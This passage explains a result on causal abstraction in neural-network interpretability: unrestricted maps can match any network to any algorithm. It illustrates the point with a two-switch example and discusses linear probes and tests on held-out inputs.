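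Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, we can map any network to any algorithm if we place no limits on the map. The test then gives no evidence about which algorithm the network uses.

A simplified example shows how a map can do too much. A network receives the positions of two switches and outputs 1 if exactly one is on. One hypothesis is that it first works out whether the switches match. Another is that it stores the position of the first switch and later compares it with the second. Suppose the middle layer consists of one number, which is different for each input:

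| Switches | Middle number | Do they match? | Is the first one on? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off, off | 0 | Yes | No | 0 |
| Off, on | 1 | No | No | 1 |
| On, off | 2 | No | Yes | 1 |
| On, on | 3 | Yes | Yes | 0 |

With this table as the map, both hypotheses pass. When both switches are off, changing "match" from yes to no means replacing 0 with 1 or 2, and the output becomes 1, as the first hypothesis predicts. Changing "the first one is on" from no to yes while leaving the second switch off means replacing 0 with 2, and the output again becomes 1, as the second hypothesis predicts. Any other assignment of four different numbers would also work, provided the network still gave the right outputs. These replacements use only numbers that the network produces by itself, so avoiding unnatural states wouldn't solve the problem.

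Limiting the map can distinguish the hypotheses. If the map can only compare the middle number with one cut-off, it can read whether the first switch is on, because the number is then above 1.5, but not whether the switches match, because both the lowest and highest numbers mean "yes". Most researchers impose such a limit by using linear maps, and Harding's test of use similarly favours linear probes that are no larger than necessary.

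Whether networks stay within the linear limit is an empirical question. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes small networks that store sequences in a clearly nonlinear form, but reports no known case of a nonlinear state playing the role of a causal variable in a pretrained large language model. This is weak evidence that there are none, since most searches have used linear maps. Linear maps are also common in neuroscience, where some researchers think they are too permissive and others think they are too restrictive. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because, without the linear limit, we have no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

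The unrestricted map makes a state matter by adding equipment that the system doesn't have, like a device an engineer might install to make the colour of a neuron move someone's arm. One way to limit this is to test the map on inputs that weren't used to build it. A table of four entries gives no output for a fifth input, whereas the Othello probes had to read boards from games outside their training data. But a flexible map can also learn to do the task itself, and would then work on new inputs without showing how the network does it. Even a linear map may sometimes do this. Tanyel and Ayvaz report that Sutter and colleagues found linear maps that matched an algorithm's answers more often than the network itself got the answers right.
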